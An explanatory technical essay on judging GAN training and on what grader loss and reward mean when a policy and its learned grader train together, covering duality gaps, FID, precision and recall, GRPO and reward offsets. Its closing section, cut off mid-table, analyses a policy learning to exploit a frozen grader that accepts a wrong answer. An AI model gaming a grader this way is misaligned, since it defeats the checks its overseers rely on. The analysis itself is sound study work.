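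In *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs with Divergences Proposed for Training*, Im, Ma and colleagues (2018) tested this approach more broadly. They froze each generator, trained a critic from scratch against it and scored the critic on test data. They tried several training objectives for the critic, including the Wasserstein objective with a gradient penalty and a least-squares objective, which pushes the critic's output towards 1 on real samples and 0 on generated ones.

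Five volunteers then compared pairs of sets, each with 100 generated CIFAR-10 images, and chose the more realistic set. The Wasserstein critic matched their choices on 128 of 131 pairs, the least-squares critic on 122, and the Inception Score on 113.

Both critics ranked the least-squares GAN first on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and the Wasserstein GAN first on bedrooms. The Wasserstein critic therefore did not favour generators trained with a Wasserstein loss, which would be an obvious worry with such a critic.

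The Wasserstein critic needed a lot of data, however. Im and colleagues trained critics on either 300 or 90,000 validation images and checked how often the two gave the same result. The results matched 88% of the time for the least-squares critic but 55% for the Wasserstein critic, little better than chance. Training a critic from scratch with the original GAN objective was so unstable that the researchers dropped that objective after the first dataset.

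Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the clearest evidence that the critic's independence matters. They trained an auxiliary discriminator alongside the usual one. It had the same architecture, loss and training data but different starting weights, and the generator never received its gradients. Once the generator was finished, they trained a third discriminator against it from scratch.

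Adlam and colleagues repeated this experiment on CIFAR-10 with discriminators of different sizes. Larger discriminators led to visibly better pictures, and the auxiliary and independent discriminators gave lower estimates of the divergence. These estimates also correlated with FID. The original discriminator's estimate on test images stayed near zero at every size, no better than a random network's. With a small discriminator, the generator drove the original discriminator's estimate to zero without lowering the auxiliary one's. Adlam and colleagues compare this to overfitting, because the generator had learned to fool one particular network.

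The minimax loss as Grnarova and colleagues compute it also needs careful interpretation, because a copied discriminator starts with whatever blind spots the generator has learned to exploit, and a short search may not remove them.

### Tournaments between saved snapshots

The approach that takes the least compute needs no extra training. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) saved 20 snapshots of both networks during a single run on photographs of house numbers, then tested every discriminator against every generator. In each match, the discriminator classified a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and each mistake counted as a win for the generator. Including real images stops a discriminator from scoring well by labelling every image fake.

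A generator's average win rate against all the discriminators rose as training progressed, roughly in line with a score from a pretrained classifier. Olsson and colleagues also applied a rating system designed for chess to the results. This system accounts for each opponent's strength, so it still worked when they left out matches between snapshots from distant points in training.

They then trained a GAN on 70,000 hand-drawn apples. A Fréchet distance based on features learned from house numbers stopped improving after 1,300 steps, but the GAN's drawings and the ratings kept improving.

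A tournament approximates the minimax loss by searching the saved discriminators for the worst case. Grnarova and colleagues tried approximating the duality gap the same way and found that snapshots from both before and after the point being evaluated generally worked better than earlier ones alone. Sidheekh and colleagues objected in 2020 that a training run may never produce the most damaging opponent for a given network.

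Tournaments have other weaknesses. The ratings are relative, so they are meaningful only within the tournament that produced them. The discriminators judge one image at a time, so a generator that repeatedly makes the same convincing picture can win. Nothing in the discriminators' training ensures that they reject images unlike those they were trained on, either. When Olsson and colleagues covered real photographs with black rectangles, photographs with a few small rectangles got the lowest ratings, and those that were mostly or completely covered got much higher ones.

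Once a generator had almost perfectly learned a simple Gaussian, the discriminators from later in the run stopped giving useful judgements. Discriminators trained against ten past generators instead of only the current one did not have this problem.

### How much a weak search misses

All of these measures replace a best response with the best opponent found by a search. This can only make the estimated duality gap too small, because a copied discriminator that falls short of the optimum makes the first term too low, and a copied generator that falls short makes the second term too high. If each search comes within ε of the optimum, the estimate is at least JSD − 2ε. Nobody knows ε for a real network, because finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable.

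When the true gap is large, a longer search can change the estimate noticeably. For the worst of five GANs that Grnarova and colleagues trained on the ring, the estimate rose from 10.8 after 500 steps to 13.7 after 2,000. The five models ranked in the same order at every search length. On one-dimensional data, where the researchers could find the best generator by checking a fine grid, the quick estimate correlated at 0.81 with the more exact one.

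The error is probably much larger for images. Arjovsky and Bottou's new discriminators separated real pictures from the samples of a good DCGAN almost perfectly, which suggests a JSD close to its maximum of 0.69. Under the theorem's assumptions, the gap can't be smaller than the JSD. But after 150 steps of search, Grnarova and colleagues estimated gaps of only 0.21 and 0.23 for their two best CIFAR-10 models. If those models' samples were as easy to separate from real pictures, the estimates were less than half the true gap.

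A perfect search might make the measure less useful on images, because the minimax loss would reach its maximum for good and bad generators alike, as the JSD did for the parallel lines. With the short search, the loss varies with sample quality because better samples take longer to tell apart from real ones. Comparisons between checkpoints are therefore fair only if every search has the same length, starting point and settings.

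A large estimate on fresh data is strong evidence against equilibrium, because the search found a better response. A small estimate means only that this search did not find one, and training the copies for longer or restarting them from different weights shows whether that was because the search was weak.

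## What did FID and coverage measures reveal that the losses did not?

The duality gap and related measures depend on an opponent, either one from the training run or one that researchers train afterwards. Researchers can instead compare generated samples with real ones using a measure that is not trained against the generator and stays fixed throughout the run. A score of 30 then means the same thing after 10,000 updates as after 200,000, so a falling score can indicate progress, as a falling held-out loss does in supervised learning.

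The Inception Score, from 2016, uses Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The score is high when the classifier confidently assigns each generated image to a class and the images together cover many classes. It doesn't compare generated images with real ones, and a generator that makes only one good picture per class can get a perfect score.

### How FID works

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, brought real images into the comparison with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The calculation has four steps:

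1. Run the real images, usually the whole training set, through Inception-v3 and record the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer outputs for each image. These are the image's features, from which the classifier works out its answer.
2. Do the same for 50,000 generated images.
3. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set of features. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
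4. Treat each set as a Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and calculate

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians. It resembles the distance behind the WGAN, but uses the squared distance that probability mass moves rather than the distance itself. FID is 0 if the means and covariances match, and lower is better.

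To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged a set of face photographs in six ways, such as blurring them, adding black rectangles or replacing some with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in every case, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." used FID to decide when to stop training its DCGANs, computing it every 1,000 updates. On faces and bedrooms, every run that used a single learning rate for both networks eventually diverged. On faces, the best of these runs reached an FID of 21.4 after 70,000 updates, while the best run with separate learning rates reached 12.5 after 225,000. The runs with a single rate improved faster at first, so an early comparison would have favoured the worse method.

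### What a single number hides

With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1:

| Generator | Problem | FID |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 0.1²) | almost no variety | 0.81 |
| N(0.9, 1) | right amount of variety, wrong place | 0.81 |
| −1 or 1 with equal probability | only two different outputs | 0 |

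Every sample from the collapsed generator in the first row is plausible, but the samples are nearly all alike. The second generator's samples vary as much as the data, but their mean is too high. Their FID scores are identical because FID adds the error in the mean to the error in the spread.

The two spikes, at 1 and −1, get a perfect FID of 0 because their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, like those of the data. An optimal discriminator would separate them from the data without error, since a continuous distribution almost never produces exactly 1 or −1. So a discriminator can detect some failures that FID can't.

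The same thing can happen with images. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) constructed an artificial set of features with the same mean and covariance as the Inception features of CIFAR-10 images, but with two separate clusters. With 2,000 samples, the artificial set had an FID of 24.5, and a second set of real images had 24.3. With 25,000 samples, the figures were 2.00 and 1.99. Chen also started from 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs.

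Chen's CIFAR-10 figures also show that FID depends strongly on the number of samples. The FID between two sets of real images should be 0, but the estimate was 24.3 with 2,000 images and still 1.99 with 25,000. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same number of images, and even then not perfectly. *TRIG* (2026) recounts that Chong and Forsyth found in 2020 that this bias also depends on the model, and that Parmar and colleagues found in 2022 that the score changes with how the images are resized or compressed.

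### Comparing seven losses on one scale

Discriminator losses cannot be compared across different kinds of GAN, because some discriminators output a probability and others an unbounded score. A loss of 0.5 means something different for each. FID uses only images, so it can rank all of these GANs.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, used it to compare seven GAN losses. They gave every GAN nearly the same architecture and tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates, for each loss on each of four datasets. For each run they kept the best FID reached at any point, then retrained the best combination 50 times from different random starting weights. Reproducing the experiments takes about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor. The average FIDs after retraining, leaving out outlier runs, were:

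| Loss | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least-squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN with clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

DRAGAN adds a gradient penalty around the real data to the non-saturating GAN, and BEGAN's discriminator is a network that compresses and reconstructs images.

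Lucic and colleagues conclude that most of these GANs reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats the non-saturating GAN from 2014. A supposedly bad loss with a large tuning budget could beat a good one with a small budget. Some of the improvements reported for the field's many new losses could therefore have come from extra tuning.

The table supports the conclusion less well for the WGAN with clipping, which has a lower average FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though only slightly on digits. But this advantage depended on careful tuning. When Lucic and colleagues chose a narrow range of settings on the clothing pictures and reused it on the other datasets, it worked well for the non-saturating GAN but less well for the WGAN.

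They also checked whether FID responds to missing kinds of sample. When they removed whole classes from one of two sets of real images, the FID between the sets rose sharply. But they point out that a generator that stored its training images would get a perfect score.

### Counting the kinds of sample

When the kinds of sample in the data are known, as with Gaussian clusters or the 1,000 combinations of digits in StackedMNIST, the simplest test of coverage is to count how many of those kinds the generator produces, as Huang and colleagues did.

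Such a count is easy to interpret, but it usually records only whether a kind appears. Suppose a generator produces one combination of digits 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. Among 50,000 samples, each of the others would appear about five times on average, so the count would be about 993 out of 1,000. Comparing how often each kind appears in the samples and the data would reveal the imbalance. The classifier that reads the digits also has to assign every image to some combination, so an illegible image can count towards coverage.

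Photographs of faces have no such list of kinds. Arora and Zhang estimated the variety of generated faces with a test based on the birthday paradox: in a group of just 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of s generated images.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
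4. Repeat with new batches.

If a generator had N equally likely images, a batch of s images would contain a duplicate with probability of about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). That probability is one half when N is about 0.7·s². So if about half of the batches contain duplicates, the generator's variety is on the order of s² images.

A DCGAN trained on faces produced duplicates in batches of about 400, which suggests it could generate at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000-plus in its training set. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to noise, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million. On CIFAR-10, a stronger GAN produced duplicate cars and frogs in batches of only 50, which suggests about 2,500 distinct images of each, although the dataset has 6,000 of each. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the problem was a lack of variety rather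 than copying.

Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The estimated variety grew roughly in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off, as the theorem about discriminators of limited capacity had suggested.

The test can greatly underestimate the number of distinct images. A generator that produces one particular face 10% of the time will probably repeat it within 20 samples, however varied its other faces are. That repetition is also a fault worth finding. The test also needs sharp images. When Arora and Zhang tried it on blurry faces from another type of model, they could not tell whether two faces were the same.

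### Precision and recall

Counts and duplicates reveal missing variety but indicate little about quality. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) aims to measure the two separately. It shows two GANs trained on handwritten digits, both with an FID of 49. The first produced convincing images of only some of the digits, while the second produced all ten, but badly. A digit classifier was on average 96.7% confident about the first GAN's images and 88.6% confident about the second's.

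Precision is the share of the generator's output that could have come from the data, and recall is the share of the data that the generator could have produced. If the data are flips of a fair coin, a generator that always produces heads has a precision of 1, because heads occur in the data, and a recall of 0.5, because it never produces tails.

It is less clear what to do with a generator that produces 90% heads, since both coins can produce both results. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore calculate a curve instead of two numbers. For distributions P (real) and Q (generated) and any λ above 0, a point on the curve is

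precision = Σ min(λP, Q)

recall = Σ min(P, Q/λ)

where the sums run over all possible results. For the 90% coin, λ = 1 gives 0.6 for both. With λ = 1.8, precision is 1 and recall is 0.56, because one can build a fair coin by using the biased coin 56% of the time and adding tails the other 44%.

To apply this to images, Sajjadi and colleagues group the Inception features of real and generated images into 20 clusters and compare the number of real and generated images in each. Because the clustering is partly random, they repeat it and average the curves.

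Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that this method can go wrong when generated images are very similar to one another. Such images may form clusters of their own that contain no real images, and precision then comes out low even if every image is realistic. Their alternative estimates the region that each set of images occupies:

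1. Compute features for 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, using another ImageNet classifier, VGG-16.
2. Around each real image's features, draw a sphere that just reaches its third-nearest neighbour among the real images. Do the same for the generated images among themselves.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one real image's sphere.
4. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one generated image's sphere.

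"Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models" tested precision and recall on four versions of StyleGAN, a leading face generator at the time. Version A made excellent faces that all looked similar, and had high precision and low recall. Version B's faces were more varied and slightly less realistic. Version C's were more varied still, but some were distorted. Version D's were as varied as C's, but nearly all were of low quality. FID ranked C clearly first and scored B and D about equally, although B seems better than D for any use. B's precision was clearly higher than D's.

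FID can also be good when most of the variety is missing. BigGAN's pictures of lemons and broccoli had very low recall but a good FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues explain that real pictures of lemons don't vary much. In the one-dimensional formula, a generated standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.81 to FID if the real one is 1, but a generated standard deviation of 0.01 adds only 0.0081 if the real one is 0.1.

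### What outliers do to the spheres

An isolated sample has a large sphere because its neighbours are far away. Suppose the real samples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the generated ones at 6, 14, 15, 16 and 17. Each sphere reaches its sample's second-nearest neighbour in the same set. The sphere around the real outlier at 10 stretches from 2 to 18 and contains every generated sample, so precision is 1. The sphere around the generated outlier at 6 stretches from −3 to 15 and contains every real sample, so recall is also 1. The generator gets a perfect score on both measures even though it produces nothing between 0 and 3, where most of the real samples lie.

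Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, propose two replacements that use only the spheres around real samples. With M generated samples and spheres that reach the k-th nearest neighbour,

density = (1/kM) · Σ (number of real spheres that contain each generated sample)

coverage = share of real samples whose sphere contains at least one generated sample

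Density and coverage both show that something is wrong in the example. Each generated sample lies in only one real sphere, so density is 5/(2·5), or 0.5. Only the outlier's sphere contains any generated samples, so coverage is 1/5, or 0.2.

Coverage also has a known value for a perfect generator. If the two distributions are identical, each neighbour of a real sample is equally likely to be real or generated. The probability that the k nearest are all real, leaving the sphere without a generated sample, is about 1/2^k. Expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.97 with k = 5. Precision and recall have no comparably simple value. For two identical Gaussians in 64 dimensions, Naeem and colleagues measured a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, compared with a density of 1.06 and a coverage of 0.97.

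Adding strange and distorted images to StyleGAN's output raised recall by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, even though the added images were worse. Coverage rose by less than 2%.

In another test, the data had ten clusters and the generator gradually shifted its samples from nine of them to the tenth. Coverage fell gradually from the start, but recall did not change until the tenth cluster had 90% of the samples, because a few scattered points were enough to keep the other clusters inside the spheres around generated samples.

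The replacements, density and coverage, also have faults. Density can exceed 1 when generated samples crowd into the densest part of the data, so a higher density isn't always better. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which coverage stayed at 1 as the generated samples became steadily more diverse, then dropped to 0 once they had spread too far to land in any sphere around a real sample. Density was also unreliable with 10,000 samples or fewer.

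### The limits of ImageNet features

All of these scores for photographs depend on a network that turns images into features, so they can't measure any aspect of an image that the features leave out.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) found that the parts of a face picture that affected FID most were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no category for faces or people, so Inception classifies a portrait by whatever else is in the picture, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. To get a very low FID, a face generator therefore has to produce things that look like these objects in the right proportions.

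They confirmed this by selecting images from a trained generator, without changing any, so that Inception's top classifications appeared in the same proportions as in the real data. FID on faces fell 11%, from 5.30 to 4.70. With features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions and was not trained on ImageNet, the same selection lowered the distance by only 0.7%, so the images had hardly improved, if at all.

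This can also happen by accident. Some GANs use discriminators pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discuss one, a version of FastGAN, whose FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's although people rated its images worse. Part of its good score came from ImageNet features that had leaked into training through the discriminator, which shows that a metric can stay fixed during training without being independent of it.

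*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared such scores with human judgement. More than 1,000 paid participants judged, one image at a time, whether each was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers about 41 generative models. A model's realism score was the share of images that people classified wrongly. No existing measure correlated strongly with it. Diffusion models produced the most realistic images on three of the four datasets and tied with GANs on the fourth, but GANs often had lower FIDs.

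Using separate measures of diversity, Stein and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the diffusion models had gained realism by giving up variety, which would have justified a higher FID. They attribute the disagreement between FID and human judgement to Inception's features. When they kept the Fréchet formula but took features from DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, the disagreement disappeared.

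The Fréchet distance and a kernel distance that doesn't assume Gaussian distributions ranked the models almost identically when computed with the same network.

None of the feature networks that Stein and colleagues tried solved the problem of memorisation that Lucic and colleagues had raised. Stein's team found clear copies of training images in the output of models trained on CIFAR-10, but none of the measures designed to detect copying could distinguish it from other faults, such as reduced variety.

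### Changing the features and the distance

Jayasumana and colleagues changed both parts of FID in 2024. According to *M3-Score* (2026), they showed that FID can contradict human raters, fail to register gradual improvements and even get better when someone distorts the images. Their replacement, CMMD, takes features from CLIP and compares them using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

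Here x and x′ are real samples, y and y′ are generated ones, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as samples get further apart. If the distributions match, a real sample is as similar to generated samples as to other real ones, and the three terms cancel.

For the one-dimensional generators above, with k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), the squared MMD is:

| Generator | FID | MMD² |
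|---|---|---|
| N(0, 0.1²) | 0.81 | 0.157 |
| N(0.9, 1) | 0.81 | 0.146 |
| −1 or 1 with equal probability | 0 | 0.044 |

The two spikes no longer score 0, because this similarity depends on the whole shape of each distribution. That matters in practice because Jayasumana and colleagues found that Inception features of standard datasets fail tests for being Gaussian, as *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes. But the collapsed generator and the shifted one still score almost the same. *CADMA* (2026) likewise objects that when one model beats another on FID or CMMD, the score doesn't show whether its images are better, more varied or both.

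CLIP may not be the best choice of network either. Stein and colleagues found it inferior to DINOv2 for this purpose, and *M3-Score* points out that CLIP was trained mostly on natural images, which makes it questionable for evaluating medical scans.

### Optimising the score itself

For years FID was only an evaluation measure, because estimating it requires tens of thousands of images, and training on that many at every step would take far too much computation. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept running averages of the generated features, so the estimate drew on many past images, but they computed gradients only for the current batch of 1,024. This let them fine-tune already trained generators to lower FID directly.

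The FID of JiT-B, a diffusion-type model that generates pictures of ImageNet classes, fell from 3.71 to 0.76. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68, so by this measure the generated pictures were closer to the training photographs than these real photographs were.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the Fréchet distance with six networks, including Inception. They divided each distance by the distance for validation photographs, so real photographs score 1, and averaged the six ratios. On this measure JiT-B got worse, from 15.65 to 22.48.

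The comparison is not entirely fair, because the original model refines each picture over many steps and the fine-tuned one generates it in a single step. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because the same model fine-tuned on features from three networks together also generated pictures in one step, and its average improved to 5.53 with an FID of 1.00.

Training on FID sometimes improved the average too. For pMF-B, a model designed to generate in one step, it lowered FID from 3.31 to 0.81 and the average from 13.70 to 10.81. Training on three networks lowered the average much further, to 4.20, but some of that drop was expected because the average includes those three networks. The distance based on CLIP is better evidence because CLIP was not used in training. Relative to real photographs, that distance fell from 23.30 to 21.07 with Inception alone and to 9.81 with the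 three networks.

They also asked people to choose between generated pictures and validation photographs. People chose the photographs more often than even the strongest generator's pictures, although those pictures had an FID of 0.77, less than half that of the photographs.

Selecting for a good score can make the score misleading, even if no one trains on it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID by 11% by choosing which images to keep. Choosing checkpoints has a similar effect on a smaller scale. StyleGAN's FID often varied by up to 14% between consecutive training iterations, so the lowest of many scores is partly luck. Someone who selects a checkpoint by FID needs a different measure, or at least fresh samples, to judge its quality.

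*AdvFD* (2026) calls the exploitation of a fixed network's features "Fréchet hacking". It keeps the fixed networks but adds features that train alongside the generator, so that they can expose differences the fixed ones miss. This makes the training signal harder to exploit, but it also reintroduces an adversary that changes during training, so loss values are no longer comparable over time. *AdvFD* therefore also evaluates the generator with networks not used in its training.

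## What do grader loss and reward mean when a policy and its grader are trained together?

When a grader is trained alongside a policy, the meaning of its scores changes during the run, as it does for a GAN's discriminator. How far the GAN results apply depends on what the grader learns.

An imitation grader learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from reference outputs, such as a stronger model's answers. The reference outputs correspond to the real data in a GAN, so the GAN analysis applies almost directly. A correctness grader learns from labels to judge whether each of the policy's outputs is right. Only part of the analysis applies to this grader, because its goal does not strictly oppose the policy's. Both do well when the policy answers correctly and the grader recognises it.

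### Imitation graders

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used recordings of an expert to train policies that control simulated bodies. Their discriminator estimates whether a pair, made up of a situation and the action taken in it, came from the expert or the policy. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Ho and Ermon show that the optimal discriminator's loss gives, up to a constant, the JSD between the expert's and the policy's distributions of pairs, so the earlier results about that loss also apply here.

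Each simulated task had a true cost function, which the policy never received in training. The policies were judged by comparing them with the expert on this cost, not by the loss.

For language models, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* use a pairwise loss. The grader gives a score r to a reference response and to a policy response to the same prompt, and its loss is

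−log σ(r(reference) − r(policy))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5 and a loss of log 2, about 0.693. That is the chance value, compared with 1.386 for the standard GAN loss, which adds up two classifications.

### The optimal score is a ratio of frequencies

Suppose the reference gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20%, while the policy does the reverse. A reference A is paired with a policy B in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comparisons, and a reference B with a policy A in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When the two responses differ, A is 16 times as likely to be the reference's as the policy's. The grader's loss is lowest when A scores log 16, or about 2.77, more than B.

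*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, which uses this example, proves the general result. Let τ be the distribution of reference responses and q the distribution of the grader's negative examples, the responses it learns to score lower. For a prompt x and a response y, the optimal score is

r\*(x, y) = log(τ(y|x) / q(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) can be any number, as long as it is the same for every response to that prompt. The proof finds the score difference that minimises each pair's contribution to the loss, then shows that this formula produces all those differences at once. It assumes a finite set of responses, each with a positive probability under both distributions, and a grader that can represent any scores.

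If the negative examples come from the current policy π, then q = π. Setting c to 0 and averaging the score over the policy's own responses gives the mean reward:

E[r\*] = Σ π(y|x) log(τ(y|x) / π(y|x)) = −KL(π‖τ)

In the example, A scores 1.39 and B scores −1.39, so the mean reward is 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 1.39 = −0.83. The same calculation for other policies gives:

| Policy (A, B) | Grader | Score of A minus score of B | Mean reward | Grader's loss |
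|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | optimal | 2.77 | −0.83 | 0.374 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | optimal | 1.39 | −0.22 | 0.597 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | optimal | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | optimal | −1.56 | −0.09 | 0.640 |
| (1, 0) | left over from the first row | 2.77 | 1.39 | 1.121 |

In the first three rows, the reward and the grader's loss both rise as the policy approaches the reference. In the fourth row, the policy gives A more often than the reference does, so the optimal grader scores B higher than A. The score depends on how common a response is in the two distributions, not on whether it is good.

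The last row is the reinforcement-learning version of mode collapse against a fixed discriminator. The policy moved entirely to A before the grader was updated, and its mean reward is higher than a perfect match would receive. KL divergence is never negative, so when c is 0, an optimal, up-to-date grader cannot give a mean reward above 0. A positive mean reward then means the grader is out of date or was never accurate.

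The choice of negative examples also changes the reward. If half of them come from earlier policies that gave A and B equally often, q becomes (0.35, 0.65). The score gap in the first row shrinks from 2.77 to 2.01, and the mean reward rises from −0.83 to −0.78, even though the policy hasn't changed. When c is 0, the mean reward is −KL(π‖τ) + KL(π‖q), so the reward can rise because the policy moves toward the reference or away from the grader's negative examples.

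When the policy matches the reference, the optimal grader gives every response to a prompt the same score. That grader would be useless for training a new policy, even though the run that produced it succeeded. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, found that reward functions learned alongside one policy can fail to train another from scratch.

### How the reward curve can move while the policy stays the same

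The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so c(x) cancels and the loss does not keep it constant during training. A grader update that changes the differences will usually shift the overall level of the scores too, because the same weights produce both.

If the policy stays at (0.2, 0.8) while c drifts from 0 to 2, the mean reward rises from −0.83 to 1.17, which looks like progress. If c instead drifts to −2 while the policy improves until it matches the reference, the mean reward falls from −0.83 to −2, which looks like failure. Since c can differ between prompts, a change in the mix of prompts can also change the mean reward.

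The standard GAN loss does not have this problem in theory, because the discriminator classifies each sample on its own. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that its raw output then approximates the log of the density ratio, with no free constant when the two classes are equally common. But the reward is often a transformed version of that output, and the transformation determines what the mean reward measures. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, work this out for four transformations of D, the estimated probability that an output came from the demonstrations. For the two-response example, with an optimal discriminator, they give:

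| Reward | Mean reward at (0.2, 0.8) | Mean reward at a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| log(D / (1 − D)) | −0.83 | 0 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| √(D / (1 − D)) | 0.80 | 1 |
| D | 0.32 | 0.50 |

A mean reward of 0.50 is the best possible result for a matched pair in the last row, but a poor policy commonly gets the same reward in the second row.

### Why GRPO ignores the level of the reward

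Both distillation papers train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The policy generates a group of responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. The grader scores each response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
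4. The policy update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A KL penalty in the loss discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

Suppose four responses score 3, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the advantages are 1.73 for the best response and −0.58 for the others. Scores of 103, 101, 101 and 101 give the same advantages, and so the same update. The offset c(x) can therefore move the reward curve by any amount without affecting what the policy learns.

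The size of the gap between scores cancels too. Scores of 1.02, 1, 1 and 1 also give advantages of 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others, if we ignore the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. When an imitation policy is close to the reference and an ideal grader's scores would be nearly equal, GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain, including the grader's errors. This keeps pushing the policy to change even when it has little left to learn.

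*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also criticises the division because it gives some prompts more weight than others. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean without dividing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this is the same, up to a constant factor, as an older method that compares each response with the average of the others. In both methods, the level of the reward still cancels, but the size of the gap between rewards matters again.

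*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, the size of the training update is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is 0.5 when half the responses succeed, and 0 when all succeed or all fail. A policy with a mean reward close to 1 can therefore have almost stopped learning, whether or not its answers are right.

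PPO, an older algorithm, is more sensitive to the reward's level. It compares each reward with the prediction of a second learned network, so a sudden change in c would distort the updates until that network adjusted. PPO also commonly subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, as *DeepSeekMath* describes. A logged reward that includes the penalty can fall only because the policy has moved further from its starting point.

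### Correctness graders

*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version of GRPO that keeps training the grader. After each round, it builds new training data from the policy's latest outputs and continues training the grader on that data, mixed with 10% older data.

A correctness grader's ideal loss has no fixed value like 0.693. If every answer is right and the grader knows it, the loss is 0. The loss also depends on how varied the answers are. Consider a grader that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and knows only what share of them is right:

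| Share of answers that are right | Best loss without looking at the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 99% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 99% |

This grader's loss falls as the policy improves from 50% to 99%, although the grader has learned nothing about individual answers. The loss falls by as much if the policy deteriorates to 1%. As in a GAN, the loss depends on a changing opponent, because the policy produces the outputs on which the grader's loss is measured. The JSD identity does not apply here, and neither does the rule that a perfect result leaves the grader at chance.

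### How a 99% accurate grader can fail completely

Suppose the policy faces a problem it cannot solve. In 1% of its outputs it uses an exploit, a wrong answer that the grader always accepts. The other 99% are ordinary wrong answers, which the grader always rejects, so the grader's measured accuracy is 99%.

Now freeze the grader and train the policy to get its outputs accepted. Only the exploit ever earns a reward. If each update raises the odds of the exploit by 10%, the run goes as follows:

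| Updates | Outputs that use the exploit | Mean reward | Accuracy on current outputs | Accuracy on the original outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 | 99% | 99% |
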